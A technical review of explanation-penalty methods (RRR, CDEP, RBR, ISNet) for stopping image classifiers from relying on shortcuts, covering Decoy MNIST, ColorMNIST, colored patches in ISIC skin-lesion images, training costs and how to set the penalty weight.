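In ColorMNIST, digits are colored by class. For this dataset, Rieger and colleagues set the target importance of single pixels to zero. A network built from units like the first one above can meet this target and still recognize digits.

The same target would not work with LRP. In a network without biases, the pixels' relevances add up to the logit, so if they are all zero, the logit is zero. Similarly, expected gradients, the competing method from Erion and colleagues, add up to the difference between the network's output for an image and its average output, so setting them all to zero makes the output the same for every image. RRR would only make the output flat around each training image, so the output could still differ between a red digit and a blue one.

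Rieger and colleagues tested all three penalties except LRP on a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. For each batch, they sampled the pixels for the CD penalty (CDEP) according to how often each position is nonzero in the training images. The test images had inverted colors. The table gives average accuracy over 30 runs and the results on Decoy MNIST, where the shade of a small gray square reveals the digit. Guessing would give about 10% accuracy on either test.

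| Test set | No penalty | CDEP | RRR | Expected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorMNIST | 0.2 ± 0.2% | 31.0 ± 2.3% | 0.2 ± 0.1% | 10.0 ± 0.1% |
| Decoy MNIST | 60.1 ± 5.1% | 97.2 ± 0.8% | 99.0 ± 1.0% | 97.8 ± 0.2% |

The unpenalized network scored far below chance on ColorMNIST because it followed the color, which now pointed to the wrong digit. RRR did not change this. Expected gradients reached 10.0%, but Rieger and colleagues report that this happened only when the penalty was strong enough to make the network predict the same digit for every image. The network was then ignoring the whole image, not just its color.

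They tried a second target for expected gradients, suggested by the method's developers, which penalizes differences between the attributions of a pixel's red, green and blue values. It did no better, possibly because expected gradients multiply each gradient by the difference between the pixel and a reference pixel. For a red digit, that difference varies across the three color values, so the penalty would act on a network that responds only to brightness, even if its three gradients are equal. Penalizing differences between the plain gradients would avoid this problem, but the experiment did not test that.

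CDEP's 31.0% accuracy is well above guessing, but the correction is only partial. The same network design reached at least 97% on Decoy MNIST with each of the penalties, so it can learn digit shapes. The choice of target is probably part of the problem, because the penalty limits only what each pixel contributes alone, and a combination of pixels can also carry color. If x₁ and x₂ are the red values of two neighboring pixels, the first invented network detects red even though each pixel has a score of zero. Accuracy rose as Rieger and colleagues increased the penalty weight, which suggests the penalty did reduce the use of color. They note that converting the images to a single color channel would solve this toy problem completely.

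On Decoy MNIST, the choice of penalty makes little difference to accuracy. All three penalties raised it by 37 to 39 percentage points, and the best and worst differ by less than two points.

### A patch in a fixed place

If a patch always appears in the same place, one mask works for the whole data set, and any of the penalties can use it. If the patch also never covers useful evidence, it is simpler to blank out that part of every image. Decoy MNIST is nearly as easy to handle, because the square is always in one of the four corners.

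This setting allows more methods to be compared. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, tested RRR, RBR and CDEP on Decoy MNIST and on a version of it made from FashionMNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothing. They also repeated the training with arbitrary masks, which should not help a network ignore the square. The first two columns give test accuracy with correct masks, and the last two show how much accuracy with arbitrary masks differs from that of the unpenalized network. All figures are averages over five runs.

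| Penalty | Digits | Clothing | Digits, arbitrary masks | Clothing, arbitrary masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9% | 58.3% | | |
| RRR | 98.8% | 89.4% | +3.3 points | +1.4 points |
| RBR | 99.1% | 87.6% | −22.1 points | −37.3 points |
| CDEP | 97.1% | 76.7% | +17.8 points | +12.2 points |

Without the squares, the unpenalized network reached 98.8% on the digits and 89.1% on the clothing. RRR and RBR therefore recovered nearly all the lost accuracy on both, but CDEP recovered only about 60% of it on the clothing.

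The arbitrary masks raise a more serious doubt about CDEP. On Decoy MNIST they produced almost all of the 18.2-point gain that the correct masks did, and Friedrich and colleagues conclude that CDEP probably fails this sanity check. Penalizing what any region contributes by itself may make the network use evidence from across the image, which would weaken every shortcut that fits in a small square. If so, CDEP's success on Decoy MNIST is weak evidence that it can remove one chosen feature without affecting the others.

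RBR has the opposite problem, since a wrong mask can greatly lower its accuracy. Friedrich and colleagues presume that training collapsed into random guessing. The average accuracy was still about 57% on the digits and 21% on the clothing, so perhaps only some of the runs collapsed. Masks that covered only part of the square were much less harmful. On the digits, they gave gains of 19.6 points for RRR, 17.2 for RBR and 17.9 for CDEP.

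In another test, they trained a network for 50 epochs without a penalty and then switched one on. RRR recovered after a sharp drop in accuracy, but CDEP and RBR did not. RBR's failure fits the earlier calculation, in which its penalty became small once a network was confident and correct. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that better tuning might have helped RBR. Until someone shows that it does, RRR is the safer choice of the three for a network that has already learned a shortcut.

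Combining penalties doesn't seem to help on the same two tasks. *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (2023) reports 98.5% on the digits and 88.4% on the clothing for RRR with CDEP, and 98.9% and 89.5% for RRR with RBR. RRR alone was within one percentage point of all these figures and required less computation.

### A patch that moves

All the penalties accept a separate mask for each image, so they can target a patch that moves between images if a person or a program can locate it. When that is difficult, the developer can mark the useful evidence instead and penalize everything else. ISNet does this with object masks, so its penalty covers a patch anywhere in the background. Similarly, Shao and colleagues added a patch at a random place in the toy color images. Their mask covered every pixel that neither of the two color rules uses, wherever the patch was. Neither approach works for a patch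 that overlaps the useful evidence, unless a separate mask removes the patch from the protected area.

The type of network also matters. A correction learned in one place may carry over to others in a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere, but a fully connected network has separate weights for each position and has to learn the correction at each one.

*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* reports a difficult case, using its own version of Decoy MNIST in which the digit and an equally large decoy swap sides. The network has three fully connected layers, and in the test images the decoy belongs to a different digit. The unpenalized network scored 15.1%, CDEP 14.5% and RRR 72.5%. CDEP did not improve on the unpenalized network, although it nearly solved a similar task in Rieger and colleagues' experiments. The two tests differed in the decoy's size,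 its movement and the network, so movement alone may not explain the result.

RRR's 72.5% is also incomplete, and the gradients help to explain why. Training reduced the typical gradient on the decoy to 0.0023, but this was still 26% of the gradient on the digit. RRR had made the network less sensitive to the whole image. ISNet's background loss is harder to reduce by lowering sensitivity everywhere, because it is relative.

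The paper's more general explanation is that a penalty on gradients controls the network only near the training images. If every seven in the training set has the same decoy, no image shows how the network would respond to a seven with a different decoy. In a two-dimensional example, RRR made the decision boundary independent of the spurious feature at every training point, but the boundary curved between the points. Only strong smoothing of the whole model straightened it.

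The proposed remedy keeps the RRR penalty and adds changes to the masked pixels during training, chosen to increase the loss most. This combination reached 96.9%. Changing the pixels covers a wider range of values than a gradient does, while RRR helps when there are too many masked pixels to try every harmful change. CD scores are less local than gradients because they measure what the patch's full value produces, but the penalty still applies only to patches in the training images.

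### What CDEP and RRR keep in memory

Ordinary training stores one number per unit for each image, the unit's activation, because the backward pass needs it to compute the weight updates. RRR also stores the gradient at each unit, because the penalty's backward pass goes through the calculation of those gradients. CDEP needs no double backpropagation, but it stores the two parts of the CD split, β and γ, which adds two numbers per unit for each feature group.

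This account does not fit the claim by Rieger and colleagues that CDEP requires "only a small constant amount of memory more than standard training". Their own measurements do not support it either. They trained the small convolutional network on Decoy MNIST with batches of 64 images and a single Titan X graphics card:

| | No penalty | CDEP | RRR | Expected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak memory | 0.027 GB | 0.068 GB | 0.046 GB | 0.046 GB |
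| Time per epoch | 4.7 s | 17.1 s | 11.2 s | 17.8 s |

CDEP used 2.5 times as much memory as ordinary training and about 50% more than RRR. CDEP added 0.041 GB to ordinary training and RRR added 0.019 GB, which is close to the two-to-one ratio of extra numbers they need per unit. CDEP's extra memory probably grows with the network and the batch, because β and γ need an entry for every unit and every image in the batch. The table covers only one network and one batch size, so it cannot show how the memory grows.

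The times also roughly match a count of operations. Etmann's formulas for double backpropagation give 7 linear operations for ordinary training of a four-layer network and 18 with the RRR penalty, a ratio of 2.6, compared with a measured ratio of 2.4. By the same count, CDEP takes three times as many operations as ordinary training, because it sends the image, β and γ through the network separately. Its measured ratio is 3.6. An implementation could in principle skip one of the three passes, since β and γ add up to the ordinary activation and either can be found by subtracting the other from it.

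### When CDEP is cheap

The claim about memory is much closer to the truth when the early layers are frozen, meaning that their weights don't change during training. Developers often freeze the early layers of a pretrained network and train only the last few. For a given image and mask, β and γ at the end of the frozen layers are the same in every epoch, so the developer can compute them once, save them and run CD only on the layers that still change.

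The saving is large in VGG-16, the network that Rieger and colleagues used for skin lesions. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, the convolutional layers produce about 13.5 million activations, while the inputs and outputs of the fully connected layers total only about 34,000 numbers. RRR cannot make the same saving because its gradients have to pass through the frozen layers to reach the pixels. This explains how RRR could run out of memory in the skin experiment when CDEP did not.

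Erion and colleagues repeated the comparison on the skin images without freezing any of VGG-16, using the published CDEP code and an RTX 2080 Ti. CDEP could handle at most four images per batch, while RRR and expected gradients could handle more. Both also trained faster than CDEP and used less memory at that batch size. Expected gradients needed about as much time and memory as RRR, and Erion and colleagues suspect the earlier comparison used too many reference images per example, when one is enough.

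This result comes from the developers of a rival method, but it agrees with the table from Rieger and colleagues on the main point, that CDEP needs more memory than RRR when the whole network is trained. Erion and colleagues also say that CDEP should be more efficient than their own method when there are few feature groups, the architecture has CD rules, and only part of the network is trained.

Freezing has two drawbacks. The saved values are for fixed images, so random cropping or rotation during training would require computing new values. The later layers also have to make the entire correction, which may be hard if the frozen layers have already mixed the patch with the rest of the image.

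### LRP and the number of classes

An LRP heatmap takes about as long to compute as an ordinary backward pass, and the original ISNet needs one for every class. CDEP computes the scores for all classes in one run, and RRR uses a single gradient. *Faster ISNet* reports that, on chest X-rays with three classes, an epoch took 240 seconds for a standard DenseNet121, 900 for RRR and about 1,300 for the original ISNet.

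The original ISNet computes a heatmap for each class. It can compute them in parallel, but each one takes up memory, so more classes mean smaller batches. On a 10 GB GPU, the batch was down to one image at about 10 classes. Beyond that, ISNet has to compute the heatmaps one after another, and training time grows in proportion to the number of classes.

The training time of the three faster variants does not depend on the number of classes. *Faster ISNet* reports these times for an epoch of 13,932 images on an RTX 3080, including validation. Deep supervision, which also applies the penalty to intermediate layers, roughly doubles the times.

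| Network | Minutes per epoch | With deep supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DenseNet121 | 0.5 | not applicable |
| Stochastic ISNet | 5 | 9 |
| Selective ISNet | 5 | 10 |
| Dual ISNet | 13 | 26 |

Training for 200 epochs would take about 16 hours with the Selective and Stochastic ISNets. With the original ISNet, it would take 26 hours for two classes, 100 hours for ten and about 440 days for a thousand. On the photographs of 120 dog breeds, the faster variants trained in about one day. The original would have taken an estimated two months or so, so the researchers did not train it. With three classes or fewer, the original is faster than the Dual ISNet, and switching to one of the other two variants saves a modest amount of time.

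Even the faster variants took at least ten times as long as the standard classifier, much longer than expected from the number of operations in double backpropagation. This may be partly because each test filled the 10 GB of memory, so fewer images fit in each batch when the penalty was on. A card with more memory might reduce the difference.

None of these penalties slows the network down after training, because the network no longer has to compute attributions. This is an advantage over a pipeline that first erases the background with a second network. In one comparison in *Faster ISNet*, ISNet had 8 million parameters and processed 353 images per second, while the pipeline had 39 million and processed 207.

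### RBR's third derivative

RBR's influence term is already a second derivative, and training differentiates it once more. A training step works as follows:

1. Differentiate the prediction loss with respect to the weights and add up the results.
2. Differentiate this sum with respect to the pixels, which gives the influence term I for each pixel.
3. Multiply I by the input gradient and the mask, square the result and add it to the loss.
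4. Differentiate the whole loss with respect to the weights to update them.

For weight i, pixel d and example n, the last step needs:

$$\frac{\partial I_{nd}}{\partial \theta_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial^3 L(z_n,\theta)}{\partial \theta_i\,\partial x_{nd}\,\partial \theta_j}$$

The software sums over the weights before it differentiates with respect to the pixels, so it never has to build the full table of these derivatives. But it must keep the intermediate values from the first two differentiations until the last one is finished. RBR should therefore take more memory and time than RRR, which needs only one earlier differentiation.

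Shao and colleagues report training times only for Decoy MNIST, where training took 9 minutes with RBR and 7 with RRR. The difference is small, but they trained a very small network on CPUs, where loading data and other fixed overhead can take up much of the time. They trained VGG-16 with RBR on GPUs but don't report how long it took.

Friedrich and colleagues had a worse experience, reporting a "huge resource demand" and that RBR was slower and harder to optimize than the other methods. They also had to clip the loss (cap its value) to keep the gradients from exploding. Several of them had helped develop RBR, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate its problems. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* leaves RBR out of its comparison because the code was not public and the method was hard to implement.

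### Comparing the options

The most recent of these timings come from *Faster ISNet*, which used a consumer graphics card that is now several generations old. The ratios between methods should vary less across hardware than the times themselves, but they also depend on the network, the batch size and the code. None of these comparisons covers CDEP, an LRP penalty and RBR together. A developer can get more useful figures by running a few dozen batches with and without each penalty and recording the time and peak memory.

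The table assumes that the developer cannot simply remove the spurious feature from the images. Costs are relative to ordinary training.

| Penalty | Suitable target | Architecture | Effect of more classes | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | Masked pixels, mainly in smaller networks | Any differentiable network | None | About 2.5 times the operations, with one extra number per unit |
| CDEP, whole network | A few known groups, or features that should count only in combination | Every layer needs a CD rule | None | About 3 times the operations and two extra numbers per unit, rising with each group |
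| CDEP, early layers frozen | The same, if the later layers can correct the problem | Pretrained network with CD rules | None | Low after a first pass to save β and γ |
| Original ISNet | Everything outside the object, including unknown shortcuts | ReLU networks | Time grows in proportion | Practical for a few classes |
| Selective or Stochastic ISNet | The same as the original ISNet | ReLU networks | None | About 10 times the time on a 10 GB card |
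| Dual ISNet | The same as the original ISNet | Networks that the longer LRP code supports, such as DenseNet, VGG and ResNet | None | About 26 times the time on a 10 GB card |
| RBR | Accurately masked pixels, from the start of training | Differentiable networks, with the most evidence from small ones | None | Third derivative, with high memory use and possible instability |

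## Worked example: colored patches in skin-lesion images

Rieger and colleagues also tested CDEP, the penalty on contextual decomposition (CD) scores, on a shortcut that was already in the data. They trained a network to tell benign skin lesions from malignant ones, using images from the public archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which collects magnified photographs of skin from many research groups.

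### The data

The data set has 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant images, 21,654 in total. Tissue examination or expert consensus established each diagnosis, and Rieger and colleagues left out another 2,247 images whose diagnosis was unknown or uncertain. About half of the benign images contain a colored patch beside the lesion, while none of the malignant images do.

*Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) reports patches in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images (46%) in a slightly different set downloaded with the same code. It identifies the patches as color calibration charts. A classifier that used only the presence of a patch would reach an AUC of 0.73 on these images. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malignant image gets a higher cancer score than a randomly chosen benign one. The classifier would rank 46%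 of these pairs correctly from the patch and the rest at chance.

*Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) traces the patches to a study of moles in children. Images with patches therefore probably differ from the others in the patients' age, and perhaps also in the camera and the kind of mole. *Conditional Dependence Tests Reveal the Usage of ABCD Rule Features* (Reimers, 2021) found that two skin-lesion classifiers used the patient's age and skin color as well as the patches.

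### Making the masks

Rieger and colleagues produced the masks without manual annotation:

1. The SLIC algorithm divides each image into segments. A patch usually becomes a segment of its own because its color differs from its surroundings.
2. A program computes each segment's average color, both as red, green and blue values and as hue, saturation and brightness.
3. The program flags segments whose average is far from a typical light skin tone.

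They repeated the filtering because patches stand out in different ways. One patch might be much more saturated than skin, while another has a different hue.

The reference color is a weakness of this method because the program could flag healthy dark skin as a patch. Lesions also differ in color from the surrounding skin, and Rieger and colleagues do not explain how the filter keeps them out of the masks.

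The filter could miss a patch close to skin color entirely. Rieger and colleagues noticed that the trained network gave less importance to patches whose color was far from light skin. They suggest that the network identifies these patches more easily, but better masks for these patches could also explain the difference.

Nauta and colleagues reused the masks published by Rieger and colleagues and found that some did not cover the whole patch. The CDEP penalty does not apply to any part of a patch outside its mask. They enlarged every mask with a 9-by-9-pixel ellipse, which adds about four pixels on each side. Anyone who downloads the masks should inspect a sample and probably enlarge them too.

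### Training the network

Rieger and colleagues used a VGG16 network pretrained on ImageNet. They froze its convolutional layers and trained only the fully connected ones, so a program can compute the CD scores for the frozen layers once and reuse them in every epoch. The penalty pushed the patch's scores towards zero. Rieger and colleagues also gave both classes equal total weight in the prediction loss, so each malignant image counted about 8.5 times as much as a benign one.

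The paper's supplement gives a learning rate of 0.01, but Nauta and colleagues took 0.00001 from the released code. A thousandfold difference could easily change the results, so anyone repeating the experiment should try both.

Every patch in the training data is in a benign image, so the penalty never acts on an image with both a patch and a malignant lesion. If the patch's own score is close to zero, the patch alone should have little effect on such an image. But the penalty does not cover the joint effects of patch and lesion, and the training data contain no malignant images with patches that would correct them.

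### Results with and without patches

Rieger and colleagues tested the networks on the full test set and on only the test images without patches. The table gives AUC and F1 for both.

| Training | AUC, no patches | F1, no patches | AUC, all images | F1, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Plain, patch images dropped | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| RRR | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
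| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

Each figure is an average over three runs. The standard deviations are below 0.006 for AUC and below 0.012 for F1.

CDEP has the best score in every column, but its lead over dropping the patch images is only 0.01 in AUC and 0.02 in F1. Variation between runs probably does not explain all of this lead. The choice of test images also adds error. If the test set held a fifth of the data, as in the study by Nauta and colleagues, this would give each AUC on patch-free images a standard error of about 0.01. The difference between two networks tested on the same images is less uncertain.

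Dropping the images also requires no CD code or penalty weight, only a rough patch detector. But it removes almost half of the benign examples from training. CDEP keeps them, so its small advantage may come partly from training on more lesions.

Results on the full test set add little. The malignant images are the same in both test sets, so the AUC on all images is a weighted average of two AUCs, one for each kind of benign image. If 46% of the benign test images have patches:

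$$\text{AUC}_{\text{all}} = 0.46\,\text{AUC}_{\text{patch}} + 0.54\,\text{AUC}_{\text{no patch}}$$

Solving for the AUC on patch images gives about 1.00 for the plain network, 0.99 for the one trained without patch images, 0.99 for RRR and 1.00 for CDEP. Rounding in the table makes these values uncertain by up to 0.02. All four networks, even the one trained without patch images, therefore separated patch images from malignant ones almost perfectly.

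The RRR comparison is too uneven to support Rieger and colleagues' conclusion that penalizing gradients impedes the learning of relevant features. Memory limits restricted RRR to batches of 16 images, and a learning rate above 0.00001 made the loss overflow, so the researchers could not search more widely for good settings. They also report no unpenalized network trained with the same batch size and learning rate.

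Nauta and colleagues trained an unpenalized VGG16 at that learning rate and reached an AUC of 0.89 on their full test set, which is closer to RRR's 0.86 than to the 0.93 that Rieger and colleagues report for their plain network. The data and other settings may have differed, but the training settings could explain part of RRR's poor result. The experiment still shows that RRR was hard to use on this network with the available hardware.

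Heatmaps provide some further evidence for CDEP. Rieger and colleagues used GradCAM, which uses a late convolutional layer to highlight the image regions that most affect a chosen class score. The CDEP network gave the patches less importance than the plain network did wherever they appeared. On images without a patch, the two networks' heatmaps were very similar.

### A malignant lesion beside a patch

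The dangerous error is to call a malignant lesion benign because there is a patch beside it. Neither test set includes an image of a malignant lesion with a patch, so neither can reveal this error.

Two hypothetical classifiers give every lesion the same evidence score for cancer, but the first ignores patches and the second subtracts 4 from the score whenever it detects one. They make identical predictions on patch-free images, so they have the same AUC there. On the full test set, the second does at least as well as the first because every patch there marks a benign lesion. But if a patch appeared beside a malignant lesion with a score of 2, the first classifier would give a cancer probability of 0.88 and the second would give 0.12.

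Nauta and colleagues created the missing images by cutting patches out of benign images and inserting them into the malignant test images. They discarded the results in which the patch covered part of the lesion, which left 361 of 492 images. They also replaced the patches in benign images with artificial skin, using an inpainting network, which fills a masked region with plausible pixels. They had fine-tuned this network on patch-free skin images.

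They tested an ordinary VGG16 classifier and a second one trained after inpainting had removed the patches from its training images. Both predicted cancer when its probability was at least 0.4, a threshold that Nauta and colleagues chose after looking at the distribution of predictions. The table gives the share of correct predictions:

| Test images | Ordinary training | Patches removed from training images |
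|---|---|---|
| Malignant, original | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Malignant, patch inserted | 19.1% | 51.2% |
| Benign, with patch | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Benign, patch removed | 78.8% | 99.3% |
| Benign, originally without patch | 53.7% | 58.6% |

Inserting a patch changed the ordinary classifier's prediction for 69.5% of the 361 malignant images. This figure is a share of all 361, because the proportion classified correctly fell from 88.6% to 19.1%, a drop of exactly 69.5 points. Nauta and colleagues describe it as a share of the lesions that the classifier had classified correctly, but the patch caused the classifier to miss about 78% of those.

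To check that the patch itself was responsible, the researchers inpainted the area it would have covered. Predictions changed little, so the large drops did not come from hiding skin that was useful for the prediction.

Removing patches had a smaller effect. The ordinary classifier changed its prediction for 21.1% of the benign images, and the average cancer probability rose by about 0.27. But the classifier still got 78.8% of them right, compared with 53.7% of the benign images that never had a patch. The lesions in the patch images must therefore be easier to recognize as benign, or the images must contain other clues. Either would fit with the images coming from a study of children.

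### Why removing the patches was not enough

The classifier trained without patches relied on them much less, but inserting one still changed its prediction for 33.5% of the malignant images. It could not have learned to associate patches with benign lesions during training. Nauta and colleagues suggest that its predictions became unreliable because the patches were unlike anything in its training data.

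This finding weakens the case for dropping the patch images. The network that Rieger and colleagues trained on the remaining images was also trained without patches, so it might make the same mistake. CDEP could do better because it trains on patches and pushes their contribution towards zero. But neither Rieger and colleagues nor Nauta and colleagues ran the insertion test on a CDEP network, so whether it would help is unknown.

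Inpainting may also have introduced a new spurious feature, since the only inpainted training images were benign. Nauta and colleagues found little evidence of this, but one of their checks gives some reason for doubt. When they inpainted random areas of patch-free test images, the ordinary classifier's detection rate for cancer fell from 90.2% to 87.0%, while the retrained classifier's fell from 86.8% to 79.3%. Some inpainted areas covered part of the lesion, which affects both classifiers, but the retrained classifier's larger fall is what one would expect if it had learned to associate inpainted skin with benign lesions. Nauta and colleagues suggest including randomly inpainted images in training if the problem arises, and those images should come from both classes.

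*Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* uses a variant of the insertion test. For each melanoma image, it blends in patches from five random images outside the training and test sets. Testing several patches on the same lesion makes the result depend less on the color and size of any one patch.

### The ruler shortcut

CDEP also left another shortcut in place. Rieger and colleagues noticed that malignant images contained a ruler more often than benign ones. They attribute this to doctors often wanting to show a lesion's size once they have diagnosed cancer. In a rough count, 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones contained some sort of measure. Heatmaps showed that both the plain network and the CDEP network had learned to use the rulers.

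By this count, about 23% of the images with a ruler are malignant, compared with 11% of all images. The ruler is a much weaker clue than the patch, which appears only in benign images in this data set, but the networks still learned it. In support of this, Nauta and colleagues found that when random inpainting covered ruler markings in a few images, the predicted probability of cancer fell.

If a network relies on rulers, its prediction may partly reflect the suspicion of the doctor who placed the ruler, in which case it would not be an independent second opinion. Extending CDEP to rulers would require new masks, and the color filter may not find thin markings that cross ordinary skin.

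The effect of a ruler is also harder to measure. If doctors use rulers more often for suspicious lesions, a network that ignores rulers will still give higher cancer scores to images that contain them. *ICON decomposition* (2026) tests an auditing method on a similar problem. It trains ten networks on versions of an ISIC data set, adding an artificial microscope-lens mark to between none and 90% of the images in the melanoma class. It then makes two comparisons:

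- All ten networks are audited on the same images, where the correlation between the mark and melanoma is only 0.30.
- The network trained without the mark is audited on several sets of images, where the correlation rises from 0.30 to 0.94.

A good measure of reliance should increase across the ten networks in the first comparison and stay low in the second.

### The 2021 reimplementation

Shailesh, Azhar and Midhush wrote Re-CDEP, the TensorFlow version of CDEP, for the spring 2021 ML Reproducibility Challenge. Their repository page, *Deep Explanation Penalization (CDEP)*, does not list the colored digits or the criminal-justice data among its experiments. For the skin images, one script computes the CD values through the main body of VGG16, and another trains with the penalty.

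DagsHub's *Wrapping up the Papers with Code ML Reproducibility Challenge* reports that the developers had to write their own version of PyTorch's "unpool" function, which was later contributed to the TensorFlow Addons library. They probably needed it for CD's max-pooling rule.

The repository shows that others could rebuild the method in a different framework. Its front page refers readers to a wiki for the experiments. Neither that page nor DagsHub's account gives an AUC or F1 for the skin images, so they do not confirm CDEP's advantage.

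Nauta and colleagues provide a partial check of the baseline. On the full test set, their ordinary classifier had an AUC of 0.89 and an F1 of 0.49, compared with 0.93 and 0.56 for Rieger and colleagues' plain network. They note that Rieger and colleagues updated their results after publication. The two baselines differ in AUC by 0.04, which is four times CDEP's lead over dropping the patch images. Small differences in the data or training could therefore matter more than the choice between those two corrections.

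### Later corrections tested on the patches

Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, look for shortcuts without requiring the developer to know about them beforehand. A vision-language model proposes descriptions of each image, and training rewards descriptions that fit that image better than they fit other images. They trained the model this way on unlabeled nature photographs, and when they applied it to ISIC, its descriptions included the colored patches. A person still has to decide that a patch is irrelevant to the diagnosis.

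Xiang and colleagues then used the descriptions to find and remove training images with patches. Of the images they flagged, 95.5% had a patch, and they found 83.4% of all patch images. After they retrained a linear classifier on the remaining images, the patch-induced error rate on malignant images fell from 74.9% to 59.9%.

That is a modest improvement, and the remaining error rate would be unacceptable in a clinic. About one in six images with patches, all of them benign, stayed in the training data, so the model could still learn the shortcut. A better detector might reduce the error further. But Nauta and colleagues used masks for all the patches and still found that inserted patches changed a third of the predictions, so better detection alone may not solve the problem.

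Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, edit a trained network instead of retraining it. They need at least one image with the spurious feature and a clean copy of the same image. For a layer with weights W, let k* be the layer's input for the image with the feature, and v* its output for the clean copy. They change the weights so that k* produces v*:

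$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}$$

Here C summarizes the inputs the layer normally receives, and Λ is a vector chosen to bring the output as close as possible to v*. Multiplying by C⁻¹ directs the change away from those inputs, so the layer's other behavior stays mostly the same.

Suppose the last layer of the second invented classifier above receives one number for the lesion and one for the patch, with weights (2, −4). A lesion alone is (1, 0) and scores 2, while a lesion with a patch is (1, 1) and scores −2. If C comes from nine inputs without a patch and one with a patch, C⁻¹k* is (0, 1), so the edit can change only the patch's weight. Setting Λ to 4 changes the weights to (2, 0), and both images then score 2.

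In a real network, the effect of an edit varies between layers. Yang and colleagues choose which layer to edit by measuring how much each layer's features contribute to the change in output between the two images. At every layer these contributions add up to the same total change, so the layers can be compared. They then weight the contributions by the direction of the possible edit and pick the layer with the highest score.

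They report that a single clean copy can be enough, and they tested the method on both ISIC and planted triggers. It would then take much less work than retraining with a penalty. For the skin images, someone would still have to produce the clean copy, for example by inpainting, and any flaw in it would become part of the target. The invented layer is also unusually simple because it has a separate input for the patch. When patch and lesion features overlap, an edit that removes one can also change the other.

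## Setting the penalty weight and checking the correction

If the penalty weight λ is too small, the network keeps using the shortcut, and if λ is too large, the network may learn nothing useful. Accuracy on ordinary validation images and the size of the penalty can both look good while the network still uses the shortcut, so developers can't use them to find the right value.

### Why λ has no standard range

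Zhang, Williams and Toni, in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals* (2024), searched λ values from 10⁻⁹ to 1 for RRR and from 1 to 10⁹ for RBR, whose penalty is much smaller. The range also varies between tasks. For RBR, Shao and colleagues used a λ 10 billion times larger on photographs than on Decoy MNIST.

Much of this comes from units. Suppose a network's first step divides pixel values by 255. The derivative with respect to an original pixel value is then 255 times smaller than with respect to a scaled one. RRR squares one such derivative, so measuring it on the original values shrinks the penalty by a factor of about 65,000. RBR squares the product of two, which shrinks its penalty by a factor of about 4 billion. λ has to grow by the same factor to compensate. The λ needed also depends on the number of masked pixels and on whether the code sums or averages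 the penalty over a batch.

CDEP penalizes scores in the units of the logits, so rescaling the pixels does not affect the penalty. ISNet's background loss is a ratio, which may be why its weight P varied much less between experiments. However, *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* reports that the network keeps using the background if P is low, and that a high P can slow training.

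A developer can find a starting value for λ by computing the gradients of the prediction loss and the penalty with respect to the weights on a few batches, then choosing the λ that makes the scaled penalty gradient about as large as the prediction loss gradient. This is more informative than comparing the two losses because the gradients determine the weight updates. The balance shifts during training, so this value is only the center of a search in factors of ten.

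Testing each penalty weight requires a full training run. On VGG-16, Zhang and colleagues measured 12.1 batches per second without a penalty, 2.6 with RRR and 1.7 with RBR. Testing ten weights would therefore take about as long as 47 runs without a penalty for RRR, and 71 for RBR.

### Which validation images to use

Validation images usually come from the same source as the training images, so the spurious feature predicts the label in both sets. A λ large enough to stop the model from using that feature therefore lowers validation accuracy, and tuning λ for validation accuracy selects a smaller value.

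Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect in *Feature salience*. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs and added a translucent watermark to some of the photographs. The watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the biased version, and on half of each in the balanced version. The table gives average AUCs over 25 combinations of data split and starting weights.

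| Training images | Tested on biased images | Tested on balanced images | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermarks | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The network trained on balanced images behaves as a corrected network should. But a developer who validated on biased images would prefer the biased network, because it scores 0.036 higher than the balanced-trained network on those images, even though it scores 0.096 lower on balanced images.

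Zhang and colleagues trained on images with a text tag that revealed the label. To set the penalty weight λ, they broke this link in the validation images by reassigning the tags, then chose the λ with the lowest loss on those images. For tasks with two classes, they swapped the tags, so every tag pointed to the wrong class. Random tags are safer because they give the network no information about the label, whereas a network that has learned to predict the opposite class from the tag would score well on swapped tags.

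A developer who can reassign tags in validation images can often do the same in the training images, which removes the correlation without a penalty. The penalty is more useful when careful editing is practical for a few hundred images but not for the whole training set, or when editing leaves traces that a network could learn, as inpainting may have done in the skin-lesion images.

If editing is impossible, images from another source can be used for validation, such as X-rays from a different hospital. Bassi and colleagues kept the weights from the epoch with the lowest validation loss, which included the heatmap penalty. This is a reasonable way to decide when to stop training at a fixed P, but it can't be used to choose P, because changing P changes the loss. Whatever the method, the final test needs images that were not used in the search.

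### Results on deeper networks

Zhang and colleagues point out that the good results for RRR and RBR came from tasks that needed only VGG-16 or shallower networks. They tested both penalties on 5,232 chest X-rays of children, some with pneumonia, and on 8,260 knee X-rays with five grades of arthritis. They planted tags such as "ABC" and "XYZ" in the images and trained VGG-16, ResNet-18 and the 121-layer DenseNet121, with five runs each.

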